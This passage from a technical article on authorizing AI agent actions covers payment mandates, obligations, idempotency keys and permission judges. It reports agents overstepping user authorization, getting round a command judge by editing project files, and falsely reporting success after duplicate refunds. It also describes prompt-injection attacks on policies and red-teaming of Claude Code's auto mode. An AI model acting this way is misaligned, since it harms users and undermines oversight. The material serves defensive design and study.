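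In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open mandate, valid for an hour, lets the agent spend up to $200 at one merchant. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the company that holds the user's payment details must check both mandates before it releases a payment credential. Ordinary software, not a language model, must perform these checks. The agent therefore receives the credential only after the exact purchase has passed.

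Reuse of an open mandate is a weak point in AP2. The protocol forbids the agent to present another mandate under the same open one unless the first was rejected, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore that rule. In the worked example, two purchases of $199 would each satisfy the $200 limit, so a verifier can stop the second only if it has a record of the first. AP2 also defines a budget for repeated purchases, which explicitly requires such a record.

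The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limits on a single payment in whole cents, but an example gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget field, so a verifier could read a budget of 1,000 as cents and stop the agent at $10.

AP2 has mandates only for checkouts and payments, so it doesn't cover the shop's refunds. The shop could copy the structure, with an open mandate for refunds up to $200 and a closed one for order A's refund, but it would have to define the refund mandate and write the checks itself.

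### Where the standards stand

RFC 9396 and the two methods for tying tokens to a holder are published standards, but the work aimed specifically at agents is less settled. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one of the more ambitious drafts, combines several OAuth extensions, with separate companion drafts for policies, evidence of consent, and delegation between agents. Like Saha's draft, it is an individual submission. It expires on January 7, 2027.

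In that framework, the token carries a rule, such as "allow add_to_cart if amount <= 50", instead of a single action, and the service evaluates the rule for each request. This avoids issuing a new token every time, but the rule alone doesn't keep a running total across requests. The rule is also a small program submitted by the agent's software, so the authorization server has to analyze it before it can safely approve it.

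The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (February 2026) covers what happens when a program does not know which authorization details a service requires. The service can respond that a token's details are insufficient and return an example for the program to use in its next request. This is convenient for an agent, but the authorization server must still decide whether to grant what the service suggested.

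The IETF's OAuth working group is drafting a specification for Transaction Tokens, which carry the context of one transaction from service to service. The draft had reached its eleventh revision by July 2026. Saha points out that the issuer fixes a token's contents in advance, while budgets, approvals and the stop switch can change afterwards. Even with a narrow token, the system therefore still has to decide whether to allow the action immediately before it runs.

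### Services, delegation and load

A narrower token works only until the request reaches a service that doesn't support it. If the payment provider accepts only a key that can issue any refund, the shop can use single-action tokens up to its own refund service, but that service must hold the broad key. The shop can still look for a key limited to refunds, use a separate merchant account with a small balance, and block every other program from reaching the provider.

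An agent may also delegate work to another agent, as when the support agent hands order A to a second agent that specializes in refunds. Madhira would require that authority narrow or stay the same at each handover, and that revoking the first agent's authority also revoke all authority derived from it. Token exchange can record the chain of delegation in a field called `act`, which names the current agent and those before it. But the earlier agents don't sign their own entries, so the record is only as reliable as the server that issued the token. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents.

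Even if each handover narrows the credential perfectly, the agents' combined spending can exceed the original limit. If the support agent may refund $1,000 a day and gives two other agents the same limit, neither has more authority than the first, but together they can pay out $2,000. To stay within the original limit, all three need to draw on one shared budget. A revoked token may also keep working until it expires, as with the short-lived approval tokens described earlier.

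Issuing a token for every action adds work, but probably not much for most businesses. In Saha's reference implementation, deciding on an action and recording its result took about 0.49 milliseconds on one machine. That excludes network time, and it includes no signing time because the implementation doesn't sign its permits. The refund service also has to store used token numbers until they expire. At 1,000 refunds a second, if tokens last 60 seconds, that is 60,000 numbers, which fit easily in memory.

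Availability matters more, because an authorization server that fails stops every action that needs a new token. A coding agent that reads hundreds of files might therefore use one short-lived token for reading a single folder, and request single-action tokens only for changes that are hard to undo. When an action needs approval, the token should be issued after the final decision. If the shop issued order B's token when the agent proposed the refund at 10:00, the token would expire long before the supervisor answered at 10:20, so the shop should issue it at 10:21.

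## What must happen during and after a permitted action?

A single-action token ensures that only the permitted refund can run. The shop may also want other steps to accompany the refund, such as recording it in the accounts. A policy can require these steps through an obligation, which is a duty attached to the permission.

In OASIS's XACML 3.0, an enforcement point that receives a Permit with obligations may grant access only if it understands them and "can and will discharge" them. Suppose the shop permits order A's refund on condition that it is recorded in the accounts. If the accounting system is down, the refund must not run.

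A refusal can carry obligations too. The shop might refuse a suspicious refund and require an alert to the fraud team. Under XACML's basic rule, the enforcement point may deny access only if it can fulfil the attached obligation, which leaves it unclear what happens if the alert fails. The shop should use what the standard calls a "deny-biased" enforcement point, which blocks everything except a Permit whose obligations it can fulfil.

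Obligations can also get lost during evaluation. If two rules permit order A's refund, one requiring an accounts entry and the other an email to the customer, an evaluator that stops at the first match returns only one of these obligations. An obligation that applies to every refund therefore belongs on the policy that contains both rules.

XACML 3.0 doesn't define specific duties, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on what each one means. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft, continues to use XACML's model but doesn't tie it to XML.

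### Duties before, during and after use

The timing of a duty determines what the system can do if nobody fulfils it. In 2004, Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, separated duties before use from duties during use. For a subject *s*, an object *o* and a right *r*, the two rules are:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preB(*s*, *o*, *r*)
stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ not onB(*s*, *o*, *r*)

preB is true if every duty due beforehand has been fulfilled, and onB is true as long as every ongoing duty is being fulfilled. The first rule makes the earlier duties necessary but not sufficient, because other conditions may apply. Under the second, the right lapses midway if an ongoing duty fails. For example, a user may have to accept a licence before downloading a document, while a free internet service may disconnect users who close its advertising window.

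Ongoing duties don't matter much for a refund, because it is over so quickly. They would be more useful when the shop's agent opens a session on the server to read error logs. The policy could require the whole session to be recorded, and the enforcement point would close the session if the recorder stopped. Closing it wouldn't undo anything the agent had already done.

Park and Sandhu call a duty that falls due later, such as a monthly usage report, a "global obligation". They leave such duties outside their core model because the duties can affect only future requests, not the one that created them. If the enforcement point never reports what happened to order A's refund, the shop can refuse the next refund but can't take back its permission for the first.

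### Four types of obligation

Saha's Agent Action Decision Protocol defines four obligations:

| Obligation | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `report_result` | Send exactly one report of the outcome | Report the payment provider's confirmation of order A's refund |
| `undo_available_until` | Keep what a reversal would need until a given time | Keep the provider's refund number, so that the shop can ask for a cancellation |
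| `execute_within` | Act before a deadline, after which the permit is void | Send the refund within a minute |
| `isolate` | Run the action inside a boundary that meets a stated profile | Run a script the agent wrote on a machine with no external network |

Every permit implies the first obligation. The second is weaker than it looks because the draft only recommends keeping the means of reversal. The deadline limits how old the decision can be when the action runs. Isolation helps little with a refund, but it could stop a script that finds the provider's key from sending it to an attacker.

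Other designs from 2026 add more duties. In the design by Raghav and colleagues, a policy can require notifications, compliance checks and audit records. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), operating-system controls can limit an approved action's access to files, the network and system calls. The architecture can also check an action's output and, if the check fails, retry, switch to another provider, ask a person or stop. Retrying would be a bad response to a failed check on a refund, because the money may already have moved.

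It also matters who receives the duty. In an example from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's head of security. The system permits the installation, then tells the agent about the duty in the tool's result. If the agent doesn't send the notification by the deadline, the system escalates. But the software is already installed by then, and a model may forget or misread the instruction. It would be safer for the enforcement point to send the notification itself. A team using Cedar would have to build this separately because Cedar can't express obligations.

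### Why an unknown duty must stop the action

If an enforcement point doesn't recognize an obligation, Saha requires it not to act and to report "not_attempted" with the obligation's name. Suppose the security team adds `isolate` to the rule for scripts, but one enforcement point runs older software that doesn't recognize it. If that enforcement point ignored the obligation, the script would run with full network access while the security team believed it was isolated. Software may ignore other unknown fields in a message, since they don't limit the permission.

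However, a new or misspelt obligation can stop every action it applies to. The shop should update its enforcement points before it adds a new obligation to a policy.

### Order A in two phases

Saha's protocol handles an action in two exchanges, one before it runs and one after:

| Time | What happens | What the decision point has stored |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The enforcement point proposes a $180 refund on order A, with a unique request number | Nothing yet |
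| 10:00:00 | The decision point permits the refund, reserves $180 and saves its decision before it answers | A permit with no result |
| 10:00:01 | The enforcement point sends the refund to the payment provider, which pays it | A permit with no result |
| 10:00:02 | The enforcement point reports success and includes the provider's confirmation number | The permit and its result |

The report must give one of four outcomes: success, failure, timeout or not attempted. The decision point accepts only one report for each permit.

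The decision point saves the permit first because the action may be slow, or the enforcement point may crash while carrying it out. A crash then leaves a permit with no result, so the shop knows it needs to find out what happened. If the decision point saved everything at the end, the shop could have a refund with no record of it.

The reference implementation always saves permits immediately but can save results in batches. On one machine, batching raised throughput from about 1,940 to 2,840 complete cycles a second. With batching, a crash can lose some results, and the shop would have to ask the provider about each affected refund. The extra throughput isn't worth that risk for a shop that pays a few dozen refunds a day.

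### When the provider doesn't answer

Suppose the connection fails just after the enforcement point sends the refund request for order A. The request may never have reached the provider, the provider may have paid the refund but its reply was lost, or the provider may still be processing the request. Resending the request would be correct in the first case but could pay the customer twice in the other two.

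Looking up a refund before retrying it can't always prevent a duplicate. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two situations. In the first, the original request never runs, so the software must send it again to complete the task, and does so within some time *T*. In the second, the original request runs after a delay δ, and lookups show the result only after a further lag λ. If δ > *T* + λ, the two situations look identical until the software retries. It therefore retries in the second situation too, and the customer gets two refunds.

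Waiting helps only if the provider guarantees a maximum processing time. A more general remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the enforcement point sends with the refund request and repeats with every retry. The provider stores the key and, if it receives the same key again, returns the original result instead of paying a second time. If the original request is delayed and arrives after a retry, it doesn't cause a second refund, because both carry the same key.

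Li tested this in a sandbox with six simulated services, such as billing and email, and deliberately introduced faults. The table shows how often four models duplicated an action:

| Fault | Most actions accept no key | Every action accepts a key | Keys, plus software that attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action ran but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The action was still in progress | 61% | 9% | 7% |
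| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Better models help mainly with the first fault, a lost reply. In a larger comparison, the six frontier models duplicated an action after a lost reply in 0.5% of cases, compared with 18% for two weaker models, because the frontier models checked before retrying. But when the original action was still in progress, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of cases. Every retry that reused the original key was safe. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time.

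When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting was much less effective than using keys. With a one-hour wait before checking, agents completed the task without a duplicate 84% of the time and took about 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys and the software that attaches them, they succeeded 94% of the time in 1.5 minutes.

The rate of success without duplicates fell from 72% to 50% when software silently resent failed calls, as many programming libraries do, so the shop should check whether its own software does this. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its final message to the customer is no evidence that the shop paid only once.

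These rates describe what happens after a fault, so they don't measure how often real customers get two refunds. A provider that refuses to return more than the customer paid would also stop a second $180 refund on order A, but it could still pay a $50 partial refund twice.

### Who should choose the key

The model shouldn't choose the key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave three OpenAI models a valid key and an invalid key for a timed-out call. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". The other two models always used the valid key. The test covered only four kinds of software task, but the shop can avoid the problem by having ordinary software store and attach the key.

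That software needs a good way to create keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, parameters, time bucket)

where the time bucket is the period in which the call falls, such as one hour. With hourly buckets, a refund sent at 10:59:58 and retried at 11:00:03 would get two different keys, so the provider could pay it twice. Two legitimate $50 refunds on the same order within an hour would get the same key, so the customer would receive only one.

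Saha recommends deriving the key from the permit. This works for a retry under the same permit, but if the agent proposes the refund again and gets a new permit, the key changes. The shop could instead assign each intended refund its own number at the start and use that number for every attempt. The shop must also know how long the provider stores keys, because a retry after that period could pay the customer again.

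### What to do when the result is unknown

Saha distinguishes three guarantees. The protocol can provide the first two: a permit authorizes at most one attempt, and the decision point records exactly one decision for each request and one result for each permit. The third, that the customer receives exactly one refund, depends on the payment provider, which issues the refund.

The draft forbids the enforcement point from resending an action unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Taken literally, this rules out a retry even with a valid key, although the draft recommends keys partly to make retries safe. Liu and colleagues give a better rule, which allows a retry if a valid key protects it or if the evidence proves that the original has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds no refund isn't proof unless the provider also guarantees that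 nothing is still in progress.

If the provider doesn't accept keys, the enforcement point should report order A's refund as "timeout". The shop should keep the $180 reserved and tell the agent that the refund may have gone through. The agent can tell the customer that the shop is checking, while an employee or a scheduled program gets the outcome from the provider. The decision point accepts only one report per permit, so the shop has to add that outcome to the record as a correction.

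### What someone needs to check the decision later

A manager who asks a month later why the agent could refund order A without approval needs enough information to evaluate the request again and get the same result. A log entry that reads "refund permitted" doesn't contain that information.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system in which each record contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier linking the record to the request. Saha also requires the record to include the state the decision depended on. For example, if the agent had already refunded $600 that day, the record must include that amount, because the same request would have failed if the agent had already refunded $900.

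The shop must also keep old versions of its policy. Otherwise, an employee could raise the limit, issue a large refund and restore the old limit, and nobody could later tell which limit had applied to the refund. Saha recommends identifying each version by a hash of its content. In the reference implementation, recording this hash added roughly 4% to the time for each decision and report.

The record must also show whether each value came from the order system or from the model's tool call. The agent's explanation for the refund belongs in the record too, but the decision point must not base its decision on that explanation.

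Saha divides outside evidence, such as a supervisor's signed approval, into evidence that passed the check, evidence that contradicted what it was supposed to show, and evidence the decision point couldn't retrieve. Wu and colleagues use five categories: valid, unknown, missing, expired and in conflict. With these distinctions, the shop can tell whether to ask the supervisor again or repair a connection.

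Saha requires a record that nobody can edit or delete, with corrections added as new entries. Such a record can accumulate a lot of personal data. The draft allows removing sensitive values before saving an entry, but if the shop removes the card number, nobody can later check that the refund went to the right card. The shop can instead record its own reference, such as `card_71`, and keep the card number in the payment system.

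Even a complete record contains only the information the decision point had at the time. If the order system had the wrong payment amount, someone who re-evaluated the decision from the record would get the same wrong answer.

### When the decision point is unreachable

An enforcement point also needs a rule for when it can't reach the decision point, or when the decision point can't read its policies or save its record. Saha requires the operator to choose one of three settings explicitly:

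| Setting | What the enforcement point does | Effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `fail_closed` | Performs no governed action | All refunds and order lookups stop |
| `fail_static` | Uses a saved list of simple, low-risk permissions and sends its records later | Order lookups continue, but refunds stop |
| `fail_open` | Performs the action anyway | The agent can pay any refund, including one above $500 |

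The draft recommends the first setting and forbids making the third the default. The second suits the shop better. Refunds can't be on the saved list because they draw on the daily limit, but the agent can still look up orders and answer questions.

An enforcement point using a saved list may not receive the signal when an employee presses the stop switch, so the list should contain only actions that the shop would accept even after the switch is pressed. The draft is also unclear about what the list may contain. It allows low-risk actions that change something, but excludes any action with an obligation, even though every permit implies a duty to report. The exclusion is probably meant to cover only additional obligations, since the enforcement point must send its saved records later anyway.

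Proceeding without a decision may be reasonable when stopping would do more harm than a mistake, as with a fire alarm. It makes no sense for refunds, which can usually wait an hour, and it would give an attacker a reason to take the decision point offline.

### Taking the enforcement point's word

The main weakness of obligations is that the decision point usually can't detect whether the enforcement point fulfilled them. A 2012 reply in the OASIS mailing-list discussion *XACML 3.0 Obligations* explains that the decision point's involvement ends once it returns a Permit with obligations. If the enforcement point then blocks the action because it can't comply, the decision point can't detect that.

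Saha's report is an improvement, but it comes from the same component that was supposed to fulfil the duty, and the draft assumes that component is trustworthy. Even an honest enforcement point can send a wrong report. For example, one experimental enforcement point for the reference implementation sends its report when it receives the permit, before the action has run.

Some obligations leave evidence that the shop can check elsewhere:

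| Duty | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Report the result | The payment provider's list of refunds | Little, if the shop compares it with the reports |
| Act before a deadline | The time in the provider's records | Little, if both clocks are accurate |
| Notify someone | The mail server's delivery record | Whether the person read the message |
| Run in isolation | The identity of the isolated machine and logs from its host | Whether the boundary had a gap |
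| Keep the means of reversal | A successful test reversal | Whether a later reversal would work |
| Delete data | A log of the deletion | Whether another copy survives |

Deletion is known to be hard to verify. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) notes that a system can hardly confirm permanent deletion in real time, but that someone can assess it afterwards from logs. Logs can show that the deletion command ran, but they can't rule out copies they don't cover.

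Saha would require anyone who registers a new obligation type to specify evidence that the enforcement point can produce and the decision point can check. The draft doesn't specify such evidence for each of its own four types, although it suggests reporting the identity of the isolation boundary. Evidence would be hardest to specify for the obligation to keep the means of reversal, because there may be nothing to show until someone attempts a reversal.

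The shop can compare the provider's list of refunds with the decision record every night, so that it doesn't rely only on the enforcement point. A reported success with no matching payment means the report was wrong. Two payments for one permit suggest an unsafe retry, and a payment with no permit means someone or something bypassed the enforcement point. The comparison can't prevent the first bad refund, but it can reveal the problem by the next morning.

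## Who decides about actions that nobody listed in advance?

The shop's agent reads error logs on a server. Suppose the shop permits only one command for this, `cat`, on files in the log folder. When the server compresses its old logs, the agent proposes `zcat`, which does the same job for compressed files. No rule permits `zcat`, so the system refuses it under default deny, and the customer waits until someone writes a rule. The shop could avoid such refusals by permitting any shell command, but then the agent could also read the payment provider's key.

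Refunds rarely cause this problem, because the shop knows in advance what a refund can contain. The problem is worse with general tools and open-ended requests. For these, the shop could have people write broader rules with software's help, have a model write a policy for each task and let ordinary software enforce it, or have a model judge each action as it comes up.

### Writing rules in plain language

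A rule can cover actions its author never thought of if it describes them by a general property, such as "any tool that only reads orders". The people who know what the rules should be often can't write Cedar, a policy language. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* describes a service that translates for them. If someone writes that the user "refund-agent" may process refunds below $500, the service returns a Cedar rule with that user, tool and limit. The translation happens when someone writes the policy, and no model takes part when the gateway later evaluates a refund.

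The sentence has to specify who may do what, and when. AWS warns against conditions like "when the amount is reasonable", which give the translator no number to use, and against "A or B and C", which can be read two ways. But one phrasing it recommends, "when the email contains @example.com", is risky because it would also accept `thief@example.com.attacker.net`. The rule should require the address to end with `@example.com`.

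AWS also checks the translated rules automatically for ones that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy. A solver, a program that looks for a call that meets a rule's conditions, can find such rules. If the translation left the amount out of the shop's refund rule, the solver would find that every refund passes. If it left the condition out of a prohibition on refunds, every refund would fail. And if a rule required an amount below $200 and above $500, no call could satisfy it.

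Such a check finds extremes without relying on the author's intent, so it would miss a limit of $5,000 where the author meant $500. Someone still has to read the rule and try a few sample calls. Making rules easier to write also doesn't help with `zcat` until someone realizes that the agent needs it.

### Progent's policy for each task

A model can draft a policy when the request arrives, which no person has time to do. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its parameters. Ordinary software checks every call, applies prohibitions before permissions, and refuses any call that matches no rule. After a refusal, the agent normally gets the reason and continues with the task.

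In the main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The policy changes as the agent learns more:

| What the agent has learned | What the policy permits | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Searching for Alice's email | Initial policy |
| Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account | Also reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages | Expansion, which needs approval |
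| The Slack account is called "alice" | The same, but messages may go only to "alice" | Narrowing, which is automatic |
| One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | The same as before | None |

When the agent follows the planted instruction and tries to send an email, no rule permits it. It can still post the summary.

Let A(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* permits. A proposed policy *P′* is a narrowing if

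A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

and otherwise an expansion. A solver decides which it is by looking for a call that *P′* permits and *P* doesn't. For the shop, changing "refund order B to any card" to "refund order B to `card_71`" is a narrowing, while raising the amount from $350 to $500 is an expansion. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one is still an expansion. As long as the system applies only narrowings without approval, the set of permitted calls can never grow unnoticed. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*.

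With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AuthGraph, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent.

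Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which the model writes before it has read anything untrusted. With updates switched off, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so asking a person about each expansion would cause few interruptions. With human review, the attack success rate was 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any malicious address. The approval studies described earlier give little reason to expect reviewers to be that careful every time.

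An organization can also add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent evaluates these first and consults the task's policy only if they neither allow nor forbid the call. The shop should therefore write its $500 maximum as a rule that forbids larger refunds. If it wrote a fixed rule allowing refunds up to $200, the agent could refund any order up to that amount, even if the task's policy restricted it to order A.

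### How planted text can loosen a policy

Updating the policy is risky because the information used to update it often comes from emails and web pages. In Progent's example, one email leads to a legitimate expansion of the policy, and another is an attempt to expand it illegitimately. The solver can detect that both would expand the policy, but it cannot determine which expansion the user would want.

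Progent limits this exposure by splitting each policy update into two steps. The model first uses the user's request and the tool call, but not the call's result, to decide whether the result could require a policy change. If so, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy. A sentence planted in the result can therefore influence what the draft says, but not whether the model writes one.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks on the policy itself. One attack planted an instruction for the model to allow all tools, another planted a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed, and a third used an automated search to find effective wording. The system approved every expansion in these tests, yet the attack success rate rose only slightly.

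The main results used the same setting, so monotonic confinement had no effect on them. Its guarantee matters only if someone or something sometimes refuses to expand permissions. The attacks mostly failed because the model either didn't propose the permissions they needed or proposed them too narrowly. That is encouraging evidence about the model, but a better attack could overturn it.

An attacker may not need a change that requires approval. Suppose the policy for order B permits a refund to any card, and the delivery note names a stranger's card as the verified one. The model might then restrict the refund to that card. Because this change narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval, and the policy would then permit the wrong refund and refuse the right one. A fixed rule that takes the card from the payment record would prevent this. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that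 stay within the permissions a task needs.

### Using the model only to extract facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role while the agent is running. The policy is fixed before deployment and refers to a limited set of facts about each action. Software reads some of these facts directly, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. For facts that depend on understanding text, a model chooses from a short list of answers, for example that a parameter came from the user or from an untrusted source. Simple logic derives further facts from these, and the fixed policy then decides.

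The policy has three layers. One limits each task to the tools and resources it needs, another prohibits certain actions in every task, and the last sets requirements for doubtful cases, such as asking for approval when a value's source is unclear. A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of facts and decision that the policy allows but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the result.

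The shop's safety requirement might be that no refund goes to a card named only in untrusted text. The solver can prove that no combination of facts makes the policy permit such a refund, but not that the model extracts the facts correctly. If the model labels the card in the delivery note as coming from the payment record, the verified policy will permit the refund.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose more open-ended tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

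| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, policy built on the same benchmark | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, policy built on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. ActGov did much better than Progent on AgentDyn, but it had a considerable advantage because its policy went through ten rounds of refinement and human review on half of the benchmark's attack cases. Progent wrote its policies without such preparation. The AgentDyn percentages are also consistent with a test that included all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks, so many of those tasks had probably been used to refine ActGov's policy, paired with other attacks.

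The last row is more relevant to actions that nobody listed. ActGov stopped every attack on tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark, but it completed fewer ordinary tasks than Progent on both benchmarks. Default deny usually has this problem, and careful verification doesn't solve it. ActGov seems best suited to a business whose agents do similar work every day, such as the shop.

The defences also prevented fewer attacks than one might expect from the older GPT-4o results, because DeepSeek resisted most attacks without them. On AgentDyn, even the well-prepared ActGov policy prevented only about 8 successful attacks per 100 attempts, and the agent completed about 17 fewer ordinary tasks per 100. That trade is worthwhile if an agent can send money and often reads hostile text, but not if it drafts replies for a person to check.

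### Auto mode judges the action itself

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't create a policy for the task, but it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. It has been the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings can't turn it on, so opening someone else's code doesn't change who approves commands.

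Most actions never reach the judge. Anthropic divides them into three groups:

| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and anything the user's narrower rules allow | Runs without the judge |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs without the judge, because version control lets the user review the edits |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere, and handing work to another agent | The judge decides |

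The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow a bad action, or the results of earlier calls, which could contain planted text. Anthropic tested a version that also received both, and it performed worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

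The judge's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs or sending internal data outside, and a few exceptions. They also explain how to interpret the user's words. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. If an agent hits a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, the judge should block the search, because the user may have meant those tokens for another task.

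The model judges actions in two stages to save time and money. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, leaning towards blocking. It reasons at length and decides again only if the first stage would block the action.

After refusing an action, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A mistaken refusal usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a person to step in. If nobody is available, the session ends.

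Anthropic has since added rules it calls hard denies. Under these rules, the judge should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user would have to switch modes or run the command personally. The judge also now receives some facts from ordinary software, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Why the error rates range from 7% to 81%

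Three tests of auto mode produced very different results:

| Test | Material | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | 17% | 0.4% |
| Apollo Research, published August 2026 | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements | Not reported |
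| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 253 actions from 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorized. A 17% miss rate on 52 such actions is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to about one in 250 calls but let more dangerous actions through.

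In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with data theft and other threats. Anthropic then improved the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. The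 attacks were more malicious than what an agent would do by mistake, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower problem. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. Each request left some doubt about how far the agent should go. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers a job belonging to that ticket but not a similarly named job for ticket 4819. The correct targets followed mechanically from the user, the ticket and the environment. A model used those targets to label each action as safe or unsafe, and a person agreed with the label in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

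The agent proposed 142 unsafe actions, and 115 of them ran. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited the project files that recorded the jobs or services. Auto mode permits edits inside the project without sending them to the judge, so all 51 unsafe edits ran. In one traced example, the judge blocked a command to cancel another ticket's job, but an edit that removed the same job from the file ran unchecked.

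File edits explain only part of the gap. Among the actions the judge did evaluate, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their tasks, which deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that people had already noticed, because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards.

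The judge's limited input probably contributes too. The judge would often need to see the list of jobs the agent had read to tell whether a job belongs to the user, but auto mode withholds the results of earlier calls from the judge to keep out planted text. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback. If the user never named a job, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

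Auto mode helped only slightly on these tasks, with agents completing 32.8% of them safely, compared with 29.7% without any permission checks. The test predates the changes that Anthropic announced in August, some of which give the judge more facts. The 81% is best understood as a warning about vague requests with several similar targets. It should not be applied to ordinary use, nor should the 0.4% be applied to a session full of such requests.

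### What the text of a command leaves out

Sometimes even a complete transcript doesn't contain the relevant fact. The command `make clean && make` usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a file in the project determines what the command deletes, and that file could list the source code too.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs an unlisted command before judging it. Caper uses an isolated copy of the project with no network access and records what the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

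Their main test had 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a tool that did only what it should:

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE, mostly fixed rules about commands | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
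| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper's judge, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, Caper's judge could prevent most of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless twins too. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins. So a strict judge with poor information mostly prevents harmful actions by blocking harmless ones as well.

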